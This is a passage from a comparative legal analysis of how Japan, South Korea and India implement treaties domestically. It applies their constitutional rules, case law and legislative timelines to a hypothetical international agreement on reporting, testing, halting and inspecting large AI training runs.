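A treaty can still reach a business indirectly, through an older statute. In 1998 a jeweller in Hamamatsu told Ana Bortz, a Brazilian journalist, to leave the shop because foreigners were not allowed in. Japan had no statute against racial discrimination by shops. The local court applied the Civil Code, using the UN convention on racial discrimination to help decide what counted as a wrongful act. In October 1999 it ordered the defendants to pay 1.5 million yen.

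### No crime without a statute

The clearest limit on what a treaty can do without legislation concerns criminal punishment. The courts read Article 31 of the Constitution as requiring a law that defines the crime and the penalty in advance, and Article 73(6) prevents the Cabinet from avoiding that requirement by issuing an order. An AI treaty might well oblige Japan to punish developers who hide a training run, but prosecutors could not charge anyone with that offence until the Diet created it.

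The racial discrimination convention had already raised this problem. Its Article 4 requires states to criminalise certain racist acts and propaganda. In a March 1995 Diet exchange, reprinted in Kobe University's course materials on reservations (2004), a Foreign Ministry official called the article fundamental to the convention's purpose. Japan joined that December but entered a reservation, a formal statement limiting what it accepted. It agreed to carry out the main criminal provisions only as far as freedom of expression and other constitutional rights allowed, and it created no new offence of racist speech.

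### Legislating before ratifying

The government tries to ensure that courts never have to decide whether a treaty can be applied without implementing legislation. Before Japan ratifies a treaty, ministries match each duty in it to a provision of domestic law. If a provision is missing, they draft a bill, which the Cabinet Legislation Bureau checks against the Constitution, existing statutes and Japan's international obligations. The government then waits for the Diet to pass the bill before ratifying. Officials call this practice *kanzen tanpo shugi*, roughly "the principle of complete guarantee".

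Japan joined the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime more than 14 years after the Diet approved it. Japan signed the convention in December 2000, and the Diet approved it in May 2003. The convention requires each party to criminalise agreements to commit serious crimes, participation in organised criminal groups, or both. The government decided that this required a new conspiracy offence, but three bills failed. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations argued that Japan could join under existing law. The Diet finally passed a statute on 15 June 2017. Japan accepted the convention on 11 July, and it took effect for Japan on 10 August.

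Japan ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child in April 1994 without passing a new law. The government had concluded that Japanese law already complied, except on detaining minors separately from adults, where it entered a reservation.

That judgment did not hold up well, because Japanese law still treated children born outside marriage worse than others. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that denied some of them Japanese nationality, and in 2013 it struck down one that halved their share of an inheritance. The court relied on the Constitution's equality clause both times, but it cited the children's convention and the Covenant in support. Matsuda accepts that legislating first usually catches conflicts in advance, but argues that this fails in human rights law because a state's obligations can develop after ratification.

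### Whether direct applicability still matters

If the ministries always did this work perfectly, judges would always have a statute to apply, and direct applicability would matter only in theory. Makoto Matsuda (not Hiromichi Matsuda) comes close to describing Japanese practice this way in a 2011 passage quoted by Tezuka, which says that Japan "almost never" applies a treaty directly without preparing the necessary legislation.

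Hiromichi Matsuda thinks this leaves too much to the executive. He argues that Article 98(2) binds judges as well as ministers, so courts should check statutes against treaties even when the treaty gives nobody a personal right. Two dissenting Supreme Court justices, Miyazaki and Uga, reasoned similarly in a 2021 case about the law that makes married couples share a surname. They accepted that the UN convention on discrimination against women probably gave citizens no rights they could claim directly, but said it still obliged the Diet to change laws that conflicted with it. The majority hardly discussed international law.

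Yamada sees the courts' caution as useful because a judge who refuses to apply a vague treaty rule sends the matter back to the Diet, which can then debate it properly. Saito worries that this confuses a treaty's suitability for use in court with its status as law. To address this, Hiromichi Matsuda proposes limiting "direct applicability" to cases in which a person claims a right from the treaty itself. Saito doubts that this removes the difficulty, since a judge reviewing a statute must still decide whether the treaty's rule is suitable for that purpose.

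Makoto Matsuda describes duties on companies better. Suppose the parties to the sample agreement lowered the reporting threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, but Japan's implementing statute kept the old figure. Japan would be in breach, and a developer between the two figures would not have to report until the Diet or a ministry changed the number. The scholars who want a larger role for treaties have a stronger case on claims against the state. If an AI treaty guaranteed developers that inspectors would keep their trade secrets confidential, a company might well persuade a court to enforce that guarantee against the Japanese government.

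### The five duties in court

All five duties in the sample agreement fail the intention condition as written, because each party promises to put them into effect, which means through its own laws. Negotiators could redraft each duty to begin "every developer shall".

**Reporting** would then have the best chance, because the threshold and the 30-day limit are exact enough for a judge to tell whether a company had complied. But a ministry probably could not sue to compel a report. In 2002 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by the city of Takarazuka to stop construction of a pachinko (gambling) parlour, because a public authority cannot sue merely to make a private party obey an administrative duty unless a statute allows it. The ministry could not fine the developer either. A shareholder might do better by arguing that directors had broken their own duty to obey the law.

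A duty of **testing** is too vague for a court to apply directly. A judge could not say how many tests are enough, or how much help to an attacker is too much. The duty might still matter in a lawsuit after an accident, as the racial discrimination convention did in the Hamamatsu case. A victim could cite it as evidence that a developer who released an untested model had been careless.

The duty to **stop** has an exact deadline of 72 hours, but it begins only with a government order, and the treaty names no Japanese official who may give one. The Cabinet cannot solve this with an order of its own, because Article 11 of the Cabinet Act bars it from imposing duties that way without authority from a statute.

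A statute already governs export licensing, and a court would apply that statute rather than the treaty. If the treaty's list included a chip that Japan's own list left out, an exporter who shipped it without a licence would not be committing a crime under the treaty alone.

An operator who refused an **inspection** would commit no crime by defying the treaty, and nothing in the five duties authorises anyone to force entry. Japanese case law suggests that courts are unlikely to find such a power in a treaty. In a case about the governor of Osaka's authority, a court held that the UN human rights covenants did not directly impose particular duties on individuals and could not give the governor powers of inspection and regulation.

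## National Assembly consent and the domestic effect of treaties in South Korea

Under Article 73 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), the president concludes and ratifies treaties, but some of them first need the consent of the National Assembly, a single chamber of 300 members. Unlike Japan, South Korea lists these treaties in its Constitution. Article 60(1) requires consent for treaties that:

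1. concern mutual assistance or mutual security;
2. concern important international organisations;
3. provide for friendship, trade and navigation;
4. restrict sovereignty;
5. make peace;
6. burden the state or the people with an important financial obligation; or
7. relate to legislative matters.

### The categories an AI agreement would meet

The last category, legislative matters, is the most important for AI. It covers matters that the Constitution reserves for an Act of the Assembly, chiefly limits on people's rights and new duties on them. *Study on the subjects and standards of National Assembly consent* (Jung and Cho, 2019), written for the Korea Legislation Research Institute, divides these treaties into three groups. Some conflict with a statute. A treaty with Kuwait on criminal investigations, for example, made the justice minister the point of contact, although Korean law gave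 that job to the foreign minister. Others cannot work without a new statute. For the UN convention against corruption, for instance, South Korea passed a law on recovering stolen assets. The rest, such as a 2008 agreement with the United States on checking fingerprint records, add rights or duties that no statute contains.

If existing law already covers what a treaty requires, the government usually does not ask for consent. South Korea joined the 1961 convention protecting performers and broadcasters without a vote because its Copyright Act already provided the required protection. A Korean government that had already passed a strict AI statute could argue that a treaty with the same content contained no new legislative matter. In Japan, by contrast, even a promise to keep an existing law requires the Diet's approval.

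Restrictions of sovereignty are harder to define, since almost every treaty restricts a state in some way. Jung and Cho assume that a treaty's subject makes clear whether it belongs in this category, and they offer no test. An agreement that lets foreign officials enter private data centres would surely qualify. If a permanent body employed those officials, the agreement might also count as a treaty concerning an important international organisation. Korean writers consider whether such a body can bind members that vote against a decision and whether members can leave freely.

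Practice has been least consistent in the financial category. In 1974 the government took a Japanese loan of 31.3 billion yen without the Assembly's consent, yet in 1980 it sought consent for one of 19 billion yen. Jung and Cho would weigh several factors besides the amount, including whether the Assembly has already budgeted for the expense. Ordinary membership fees for an AI inspectorate might therefore not need a consent vote if they were already in the budget.

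The word "important" was added to the second and sixth categories in 1980. Officials revising the Constitution that year complained that 32 per cent of South Korea's treaties needed consent, compared with 11.1 per cent in Japan and 6.2 per cent in the United States. They wanted the National Assembly to vote on fewer treaties, and the new wording gave the government more room to avoid those votes.

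### From an agreed text to the official gazette

The Foreign Ministry describes the procedure in *Domestic Procedure for Treaty Making*. For a treaty with one other state, the steps run as follows:

1. The ministry responsible for the subject decides that a treaty is necessary, and negotiators agree a text under the foreign minister's direction.
2. The Foreign Ministry's International Legal Affairs Bureau checks the text and its Korean version.
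3. The Ministry of Government Legislation, the government's legal office, reviews the treaty and decides whether it needs the Assembly's consent.
4. Vice-ministers discuss it, generally on a Thursday, and the State Council (the cabinet) considers it, generally on a Tuesday.
5. The president approves the text, with the prime minister and foreign minister countersigning, and a representative signs the treaty.
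6. If the treaty needs consent, the government submits a ratification bill. A committee examines it before the full Assembly votes.
7. The government ratifies the treaty or notifies the other state that it has finished its domestic procedures.
8. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety promulgates the treaty in the official gazette, which gives it domestic effect.

Treaties among many states follow much the same course. The Assembly can accept or refuse a treaty but cannot amend it.

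Under Article 49, more than half of the Assembly's members must attend and a majority of those present must vote in favour. With the minimum of 151 members present, 76 votes would be enough. Ordinary bills need the same majority, so a government that can win consent for an AI treaty can normally also pass the statute to implement it. In Japan, by contrast, the upper house can make the statute much harder to pass. President Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party is also in a strong position, having won 175 seats with its satellite party in April 2024.

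The Korean government also does not have to resubmit pending business when a session ends, because Article 51 carries it over until the members' four-year term expires. The present Assembly's term expires in May 2028.

The time between signature and consent depends heavily on politics. The table uses dates from Jung and Cho for the extradition, fingerprint and Kuwait treaties, and adds three better-known agreements.

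| Treaty | Signed | Assembly consent | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extradition treaty with Japan | 8 April 2002 | 19 April 2002 | 11 days |
| Agreement on the cost of US forces | 4 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 24 days |
| Fingerprint agreement with the United States | 7 November 2008 | 13 December 2008 | 36 days |
| Criminal assistance treaty with Kuwait | 26 March 2007 | 29 February 2008 | 340 days |
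| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership | 15 November 2020 | 2 December 2021 | 382 days |
| Free trade agreement with the United States | 30 June 2007 | 22 November 2011 | Over four years |

The free trade agreement took longest partly because the two governments renegotiated it and partly because opposition members fought it until the day of the vote, when one of them set off a tear-gas canister in the chamber. An AI treaty with strict duties on Naver or Samsung would probably provoke less anger than one about beef and rice, but the companies would have time to lobby.

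South Korea has concluded most of its treaties without the National Assembly's consent. Of the 3,379 treaties it had concluded by January 2021, 707 (20.9 per cent) had received consent, as Na reported in *The 'Treaty Ratification Consent Right' in a Difficult Position*. Yun (2025), in *Dualist Dilemma in International Human Rights Law at the Korean Constitutional Court*, counts 3,570 treaties in force at the end of 2024 but does not give the number that received consent.

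### The rank of a treaty in Korean law

Article 6(1) provides that treaties "duly concluded and promulgated under the Constitution" have the same effect as domestic laws. A treaty therefore needs no statute to become part of Korean law. According to Yun, most international lawyers read the article as monist, but most constitutional lawyers see two separate legal orders and look to the Constitution to determine which international rules can enter domestic law.

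Article 6(1) does not specify which "domestic laws" a treaty equals. Most constitutional lawyers give a treaty the rank of a statute only if the Assembly consented to it. They rank other treaties lower, because otherwise the president could change a statute just by making an agreement with a foreign government. Many give these treaties the rank of presidential decrees. International lawyers tend to reply that Article 6(1) makes no such distinction. The constitutional lawyers have the better argument where a treaty burdens private companies, because Article 37(2) allows the state to restrict people's freedoms only by Act, and a treaty on which the Assembly never voted is hard to treat as an Act.

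A treaty's rank also determines which court can set it aside. Under Article 107, an ordinary court must ask the Constitutional Court whether a law is constitutional, while the Supreme Court makes the final ruling on decrees. In 2001 the Constitutional Court accepted that it could review treaty provisions on the legal immunity of the International Monetary Fund, because the Assembly's consent had given the treaty the force of a statute. A developer challenging an approved AI treaty would have to persuade six of the Constitutional Court's nine justices.

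Even an approved treaty is weaker in South Korea than in Japan, where treaties outrank statutes. When a treaty and a statute conflict, Korean courts generally apply the later one, according to Heikal's *International Treaty Enforcement Between Constitutional Text and Institutional Practice* (2025). If the Assembly passed a law in 2028 exempting training runs below 10^27 operations, Korean judges would probably follow it, although South Korea would then breach the sample agreement.

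### A customs offence, school meals and ceramic tiles

The most useful Korean cases come from trade law. In 97Hun-Ba65, decided in November 1998, a person prosecuted for a customs offence argued before the Constitutional Court that the Marrakesh Agreement, which founded the World Trade Organization (WTO), had made the punishment heavier even though the Constitution allows punishment only under an Act. The court rejected this argument. It held that the agreement had the same effect as domestic law, so a new offence or heavier penalty resulting from it was equivalent to one under domestic law.

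No Japanese ruling described earlier goes so far. But Korean statutes already contained the customs offence and its penalties, and the treaty only affected how severely they applied, so the court did not need its remark about new offences to decide the case. Prosecutors would have trouble relying on that remark under the sample agreement, which specifies no fine or prison term for a developer who hides a training run. The ruling would be more useful if a Korean statute already punished developers for failing to report runs above "the threshold set by treaty". If the Assembly then consented to a lower threshold, a developer could hardly complain that no Act had authorised the change.

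In September 2005, the Supreme Court annulled a North Jeolla Province ordinance because it broke the GATT's rule against treating imports worse than domestic goods. The provincial council had passed the ordinance to support schools that used farm produce from the province in their meals, and the province's superintendent of education asked the court to annul it. The court reasoned that the GATT had the same rank as statutes, which local ordinances must comply with.

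In January 2009, however, the Supreme Court held that a private company could not rely on the WTO's agreement on dumping to have anti-dumping duties cancelled. The government had imposed these duties, which are extra charges on goods sold abroad too cheaply, on ceramic tiles from China, and a Chinese producer argued that they violated the agreement. The Court held that the agreement created rights and obligations between states, which should take their disputes to the WTO, and had no direct effect for private parties.

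The Assembly had consented to both agreements, so rank alone cannot explain why the 2005 and 2009 cases ended differently. The tile company needed a personal right, while the superintendent, a public official asking the court to compare two rules, did not.

The 2009 ruling suggests that a developer could not use an AI treaty to challenge ministry rules that were stricter than the treaty allowed. A ministry that tried to enforce the treaty against a developer without a statute would face a similar objection, because the five duties in the sample agreement are promises between states. The 2005 ruling would be more useful against a province that tried to attract data centres by exempting them from the treaty's rules.

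Korean courts apply some treaties directly. Heikal cites the New York Convention on foreign arbitration awards, under which the Supreme Court has allowed a winning party to enforce its award. The convention is fairly exact about what a judge must do, and judges already know how to enforce a debt. Courts are much more cautious with human rights treaties. Yun cites a survey of 3,186 decisions between 1992 and 2019 that mentioned such treaties, in which courts accepted only 120 claims based on them. Conscientious objectors to military service brought most of the cases, so the figure overstates the courts' reluctance in other areas. Still, Heikal finds no settled Korean doctrine on when a treaty can apply without a statute, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on a treaty alone to order a halt to a training run.

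### A $350 billion memorandum that was not a treaty

The strongest recent test of Article 60(1) came from a memorandum of understanding on strategic investment, which South Korea and the United States signed on 14 November 2025. It provides for 150 billion dollars of investment in American shipbuilding and another 200 billion in fields such as energy, semiconductors and AI. The US president selects the projects funded by the 200 billion, and South Korea need not pay more than 20 billion dollars a year for them.

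The government did not ask the Assembly for consent. According to *Korea-US joint fact sheet does not require Assembly ratification* (2025), Foreign Minister Cho Hyun told members that Washington had preferred a memorandum from the start and that the text contained no mandatory provisions. Finance Minister Koo Yoon-cheol relied on paragraph 25, which describes the memorandum as an administrative agreement that creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Koo added that ratification would bind South Korea but not the United States, according to Asia Economy's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Clash Over Tariff Negotiation Ratification at Finance Committee*.

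Park Dae-chul of the opposition People Power Party told the same committee that, because the agreement would cost about 510 trillion won, it needed the Assembly's consent whatever its title. The party's floor leader, Song Unseok, then called the government's plan to pass a binding law for a non-binding memorandum "the height of contradiction", according to Asia Economy's *First Budget of the Lee Administration... Populist Spending Will Be Removed* (2025).

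Park was right that the document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. Under international law, that depends on whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, and some memoranda of understanding are treaties. Paragraph 25 was therefore the government's best point, because Article 60(1) covers only treaties. Koo's warning about ratification was legally weaker, because a National Assembly vote cannot turn a text that both governments wrote as non-binding into an international obligation.

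The contradiction Song sees is not really one either, because a government needs legal authority and money to carry out a promise at home whether or not the promise binds it internationally. Paragraph 27 of the memorandum states that domestic legislation may be necessary.

The opposition had a better case on substance. Under paragraph 9, South Korea may refuse to fund a project, but the United States may then impose tariffs on Korean goods at a rate its president chooses. Korea Economic Institute of America's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* describes the tariff threat as the means of enforcement. If Article 60(1) exists to let the Assembly decide on heavy commitments, a non-binding text backed by that penalty deserves a vote as much as many treaties do.

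The Assembly got a vote on a statute rather than on ratification. The Democratic Party's floor leader introduced the bill on 26 November 2025, which met the American condition for cutting tariffs on Korean cars from 25 to 15 per cent, backdated to 1 November, according to a newsletter by the law firm Yoon & Yang. The bill then stalled. President Trump threatened to restore the 25 per cent rate, and the opposition renewed its call for ratification in January. According to Asia Economy's *Special Committee on Investment in the U.S. Starts Work* (2026), the Assembly set up a special committee on 9 February, which held a hearing on 24 February even though the US Supreme Court had by then ruled against the tariffs that started the negotiations.

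The Special Act passed on 12 March 2026 by 226 votes to eight, with eight abstentions, as reported in JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026). The government promulgated it five days later, and it took effect on 18 June, according to a June 2026 brief by the accounting firm Samil PwC. That was 216 days after the signing of the memorandum.

The Act gave the Assembly a continuing role in approving projects. It created a public investment corporation and committees to examine risk and commercial sense, and it allowed an Assembly subcommittee to approve projects that make no commercial sense but serve national security or protect supply chains (Korea Economic Institute of America, *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act*, 2026). Osterberg's *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment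 MOU* (2026) notes that Japan had announced several projects by August while South Korea had announced none, and attributes part of the delay to building these institutions.

Despite scrutiny, by October the corporation had transferred 2.4 billion dollars for an energy project in Texas before its risk committee held a required meeting. Members of both main parties criticised this at an Assembly audit (Lee, 2026, *Korea-US Strategic Investment Corp. grilled over risk management*).

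South Korea could handle an AI agreement the same way, by signing a non-binding text on training runs and passing a statute that contains the reporting duty, the power to stop a run and the penalties. The statute would bind developers in South Korea as firmly as a treaty would. Other governments would have less assurance, because a later Assembly could repeal the statute without breaching a treaty. The process may also take longer than seven months unless another country applies pressure similar to the tariff threat.

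### Bills to let the Assembly decide earlier

Under the present procedure, the executive decides whether a treaty needs the Assembly's consent. Jung and Cho criticise the executive's legal office for inconsistency. When it reviewed the 2018 Pyongyang declaration with North Korea, the office considered whether the declaration would impose a serious financial burden but apparently not whether it raised legislative matters, although it had considered both for a military agreement with the North. Na mentions similar disputes over an American missile-defence system in 2016, an intelligence agreement with Japan and a secret military agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

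Assembly members who believe the government has bypassed the Assembly's right to consent to a treaty have little recourse in court. When the government omitted side agreements on rice imports from a treaty it submitted to the Assembly, some members took the matter to the Constitutional Court. The court dismissed the case in 2007 because the right to consent belongs to the Assembly as a whole and individual members cannot sue on its behalf. The Assembly itself will seldom sue when the president's party holds a majority.

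Reformers have tried to settle the matter by statute since 1992. Na reports that they submitted a treaty procedure bill in every Assembly and that each one failed amid opposition from the government and others. The 2021 version had better prospects because its sponsor, Hong Ik-pyo, was the ruling party's policy chief. It would have required the government to submit its plans for a treaty and report on the negotiations. Foreign Minister Chung Eui-yong objected that the law should not excessively restrict the president's treaty power. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

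Trade is the exception. Since 2012, a separate Act has required the government to report its plans for major trade negotiations to the Assembly. The Act would be of little use for an AI treaty about training runs and inspections, because such a treaty would not open markets.

### Classifying the sample agreement

The sample agreement would need consent, most clearly because of its legislative content. The duties differ when taken one at a time.

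| Duty | Category under Article 60(1) | Consent needed for this duty alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Legislative matters | Yes, unless a statute already requires the same reports |
| Testing | Legislative matters | Yes, unless a statute already requires the same tests |
| Stopping | Legislative matters | Yes |
| Export licensing | Possibly legislative matters | Probably not, if existing export law covers the listed items |
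| Inspection | Sovereignty, legislative matters and perhaps an important international organisation | Yes |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, may already cover part of the first two duties. The National Assembly would still have to vote on the whole treaty because of the inspection duty, even if every other duty were already Korean law. To avoid that vote, negotiators would have to remove both inspection and the power to stop a run, probably the two duties other governments would value most.

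Later changes could be easier, because the foreign minister can conclude some minor agreements without the State Council or the president. These agreements, which Jung and Cho call notice-type treaties, usually carry out or adjust an earlier treaty and are published as a notice in the gazette. The parties might use one to change the form on which developers report a run. Using one to lower the reporting threshold would be riskier, because more developers would then have to report. The government would be safer asking the Assembly for consent again, or having it authorise such changes when it passes the implementing statute.

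## How India makes treaties and gives them domestic effect

India's government can sign and ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament, so it could commit to the sample agreement sooner than Japan or South Korea could. Article 73 of the Constitution extends the central government's executive power to every matter on which Parliament may make laws, and the Constitution has no list of treaties that need approval. Most of the matters on which Parliament may make laws appear in the Union List, one of three lists that divide subjects between Parliament and the states. Entry 13 covers international conferences and the implementation of their decisions. Entry 14 covers "entering into treaties and agreements with foreign countries" and implementing them.

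Because treaty-making is on the Union List (Entry 14), Parliament could regulate how the government makes treaties, or forbid some kinds altogether. It has never passed such a law, so the Cabinet decides. *Treaty-Making Power Under Our Constitution* (2001), a consultation paper from the National Commission to Review the Working of the Constitution, argues that the power therefore belongs to Parliament and that the executive has it only by default. That is a fair reading of Entry 14, but it makes no practical difference until Parliament legislates.

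### From a ministry to ratification

The ministry responsible for the subject usually leads the work on a treaty, together with the Ministry of External Affairs. For AI, it would probably be the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. According to experts the Commission consulted, the ministry gathers the views of other ministries and settles their differences before asking the Cabinet to approve the treaty. It must also work out with the Law Ministry's Department of Legal Affairs whether India needs a new statute or an amendment. A representative then signs the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, the government issues an instrument in the President's name and sends it to the treaty's depositary.

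Ministers sometimes consult Parliament by putting a treaty before it, as they did with the 1971 friendship treaty with the Soviet Union and the 1972 Shimla Agreement with Pakistan. The Commission thought such cases too few and too political to amount to a practice.

### Legislating on subjects reserved to the states

State legislatures normally have exclusive power over the subjects on the State List, which include police, land and agriculture. Article 253 makes an exception by letting Parliament make any law for any part of India to implement a treaty or "any decision made at any international conference, association or other body", as printed in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Relations Between the Union and the States*.

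The exception avoids a problem Canada had in 1937, when the Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, held that the federal parliament could not implement treaties on matters reserved to the provinces. The Commission presumes that the drafters of India's Constitution knew of the ruling and deliberately departed from it.

The 1948 draft mentioned only treaties, agreements and conventions. On 14 October 1949, a member of the Constituent Assembly proposed adding the words about conferences, and the Assembly adopted them without debate, according to the drafting history in *Legislation for giving effect to international agreements*. The debates therefore do not help in deciding what counts as a "decision".

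Article 253 of the Constitution allows Parliament to legislate to carry out a summit declaration that is not a treaty. The best precedent is the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986, which Parliament passed to carry out decisions of the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm. The Stockholm declaration did not bind countries as a treaty would. CaseMine's *Article 253 of the Constitution of India* describes a 1996 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Act prevails over inconsistent state laws.

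Parliament could therefore try to base an AI law on the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. The declaration's voluntary wording weakens that basis, because it is not clear that the endorsers decided anything, and CaseMine lists the status of non-binding decisions among the open questions about Article 253. A law that lets a minister halt a training run could hardly be said to implement the declaration. Parliament would have a much stronger argument if a later summit resolved that governments should require reports of large training runs.

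Parliament may not need Article 253 for most of an AI statute. Article 248 gives it exclusive power over subjects on neither the State List nor the Concurrent List (subjects on which both Parliament and the states can legislate), and neither list mentions AI. Article 253 would be more useful where the statute covered state subjects, such as land for data centres. It overrides only the division of legislative powers, so the statute would still have to respect fundamental rights.

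### What the government can do alone

A border dispute with Pakistan helped settle how far the government can carry out an agreement without legislation. In September 1958 the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers agreed to divide Berubari, a small area that India governed as part of West Bengal, and to exchange enclaves, pockets of each country's land inside the other. The President asked the Supreme Court of India whether the government needed a law to do this. The government argued that it was only settling a boundary. In *In Re* (1959), cited by the year of the request, the court advised that the agreement gave away Indian territory and so required a constitutional amendment. Parliament passed one in 1960. India did not exchange the enclaves until 2015, by then with Bangladesh, and needed another amendment to do so.

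The government won the second dispute. India and Pakistan had fought in 1965 over the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh on the western border, and then agreed to accept a tribunal's ruling. In February 1968 the tribunal gave Pakistan about 350 of the 3,500 square miles in dispute. Several citizens, including the politician Madhu Limaye, asked the courts to stop the government from handing over the land without a constitutional amendment. Chief Justice Hidayatullah (1969), writing for the majority in *Maganbhai Ishwarbhai Patel Etc. vs Union Of India (Uoi) And Anr*, rejected the claim because the boundary had never been certain, so fixing it did not transfer Indian territory.

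Justice Shah agreed in a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more. He wrote that the government may bind India internationally without legislation, but needs a statute if the treaty would "restrict the rights of citizens or others" or change the law. The Rann award did neither. Nobody lived, farmed or owned land in the area, and water covered most of it for four months of the year.

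A case about a private data centre would be very different from the one about that marsh. Shah's words "or others" would also allow a foreign developer, though not an Indian citizen, to object to an order that lacked a statutory basis. Hidayatullah added that the executive cannot gain new rights against citizens by making a treaty, and that a treaty cannot by itself create a criminal offence. South Korea's Constitutional Court left more room for treaty-based offences in its 1998 customs case.

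### Two debtors and a social worker

In *Jolly George Verghese & Anr. Vs. The Bank of Cochin* (1980), Justice Krishna Iyer of the Supreme Court of India held that judges must follow Indian law, rather than the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, until Indian law is changed to fit the Covenant. The bank had won a judgment against two debtors, and a court had issued a warrant for their arrest. India had already joined the Covenant, and Article 11 forbids imprisoning people merely because they cannot meet a contractual obligation.

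The debtors won their appeal anyway. The Code of Civil Procedure allowed prison for a debtor who had once been able to pay, even if the money was gone. The Court read this narrowly, requiring a creditor to show bad faith or a present ability to pay. It based this reading on the constitutional right to personal liberty and found support in the Covenant.

In *Vishaka v State of Rajasthan* (1997) the Court went much further. A group of men had raped Bhanwari Devi, a social worker who had tried to stop a child marriage. Women's groups asked the Court to protect women at work, since India had no law on workplace harassment. The judges used the UN convention on discrimination against women to interpret the constitutional rights to equality and to work, and issued guidelines for employers. According to LSE's *Vishaka v State of Rajasthan*, until the legislature acted, the guidelines counted as law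 under Article 141, which makes the Supreme Court's rulings binding on other courts. A statute replaced them in 2013, as LegalFly's *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan (1997)* notes, so for 16 years private employers had duties based partly on a treaty without an Act of Parliament.

In *Vishaka*, the Court started from fundamental rights and used the convention to interpret them. The case would therefore help enforce an AI treaty without legislation only where a commitment can be tied to a fundamental right. Someone harmed by an untested model might argue that the right to life requires testing before release, and cite the sample agreement in support. But it would be very hard to find a fundamental right that requires a company to report a training run of 10^26 operations.

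### Treaties that take effect by notification

Indian tax law has a faster way to give treaties domestic effect, which an AI statute could copy. In Section 90 of the Income Tax Act 1961, which a new tax Act has since replaced, Parliament authorised the government in advance to put the terms of tax treaties into force by publishing a notification, without a separate vote on each treaty.

The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Union of India v Azadi Bachao Andolan* (2003). A campaign group had challenged a circular requiring tax officials to accept Mauritian residence certificates from investors who claimed benefits under India's tax treaty with Mauritius. The Delhi High Court struck down the circular, but the Supreme Court restored it, holding that once the government notifies a tax treaty, the treaty's terms prevail over the ordinary provisions of the Act. The judges said Parliament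 had created the power so that the executive could negotiate these treaties and implement them quickly.

Twenty years later, the Court decided what happens if the government does not issue a notification. India's tax treaties with the Netherlands, France and Switzerland promised those countries any lower rate that India later gave to another member of the OECD. India then signed treaties with Slovenia, Lithuania and Colombia, which joined the OECD afterwards. Companies including Nestlé argued that the lower rates applied to them automatically. Two Dutch companies wanted to pay 5 per cent tax on dividends instead of 10. The Delhi High Court agreed with the companies.

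The Supreme Court reversed this in October 2023, in the judgment reprinted in TaxGuru's *Assessing Officer Circle (International Taxation) Vs Nestle SA*. It held that companies gain no rights from such a clause until the government notifies it, and that the third country must already belong to the OECD when it makes its treaty with India. Since the companies needed a notification even to get a lighter burden, a ministry that wanted to impose a heavier one would be in a weaker position.

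Goel (2023), in *Democratizing International Tax Law*, welcomes the ruling because otherwise taxpayers and officials could each decide whether a clause was active. Goel also notes that the Court did not consider whether the government may lawfully delay performing a promise it is able to keep. Foreign governments can respond to such a delay, and Switzerland stopped applying the lower rate on its own side in January 2025.

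The dates in the judgment show that India can notify a treaty soon after it enters into force. India notified its treaty with the United States two days after it entered into force in December 1990. Notification took 31 days for the treaty with Finland in 2010 and 108 days for the 1993 treaty with the United Kingdom.

Indian law therefore requires a statute when a treaty would restrict anyone's rights or change existing law. The judgment, in TaxGuru's text, cites an earlier decision that also requires a statute for treaties that involve raising or spending money, or that give the government new powers for the courts to recognise. If an Act already delegates the necessary power, the government can use it without going back to Parliament. It can carry out other treaties by executive action alone.

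### An ordinance when Parliament is not sitting

Under Article 123, the President can issue an ordinance on the Cabinet's advice if circumstances require immediate action and at least one house of Parliament is not in session. An ordinance has the same force as an Act and can cover anything on which Parliament could legislate, including the implementation of a treaty under Article 253.

The government must lay the ordinance before both houses when they reassemble, and it lapses six weeks later unless Parliament has replaced it with an Act. Both houses can end it sooner by resolution. No more than six months may pass between sessions, so a single ordinance can last at most about seven and a half months.

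India has used ordinances to meet treaty deadlines, with mixed results. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, required India to start receiving applications for drug patents on 1 January 1995. The President issued an ordinance the day before, but it lapsed on 26 March because the upper house had not passed the replacement bill. The government told the patent office to keep accepting applications. The United States brought a complaint, and in December 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body found that these administrative instructions had no sound legal basis. Parliament did not pass a replacement statute until March 1999. An ordinance issued in December 2004 to meet a later TRIPS deadline stayed in force until Parliament passed an Act the following spring.

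Some governments have avoided the six-week limit by issuing the same ordinance again. The state of Bihar did this for years under its governor's similar power. In *D.C. Wadhwa v State of Bihar* (1987), the Supreme Court considered 256 ordinances that Bihar had kept in force for between one and 14 years, and called the practice a fraud on the Constitution. In *Krishna Kumar Singh v State of Bihar* (2017), seven judges considered a series of Bihar ordinances that had taken control of 429 private Sanskrit schools. They held that governments must lay ordinances before the legislature, and that rights and liabilities under an ordinance do not automatically survive it. A developer fined under an AI ordinance that later lapsed would cite that case.

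### How long the statutes take

Parliament has often taken years to pass a statute implementing a treaty that India had already accepted. The table covers laws outside arms control and measures the delay up to the President's assent, the last step in making an Act.

| Statute | International starting point | Assent | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment (Protection) Act | Stockholm conference ended, 16 June 1972 | 23 May 1986 | Nearly 14 years |
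| Biological Diversity Act | India ratified the convention, 18 February 1994 | 5 February 2003 | Nearly 9 years |
| Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act | India ratified the convention, 1 October 2007 | 27 December 2016 | Over 9 years |
| Protection of Interests in Aircraft Objects Act | India joined the convention, 31 March 2008 | 16 April 2025 | 17 years |
| Recycling of Ships Act | India joined the convention, 28 November 2019 | 13 December 2019 | 15 days |

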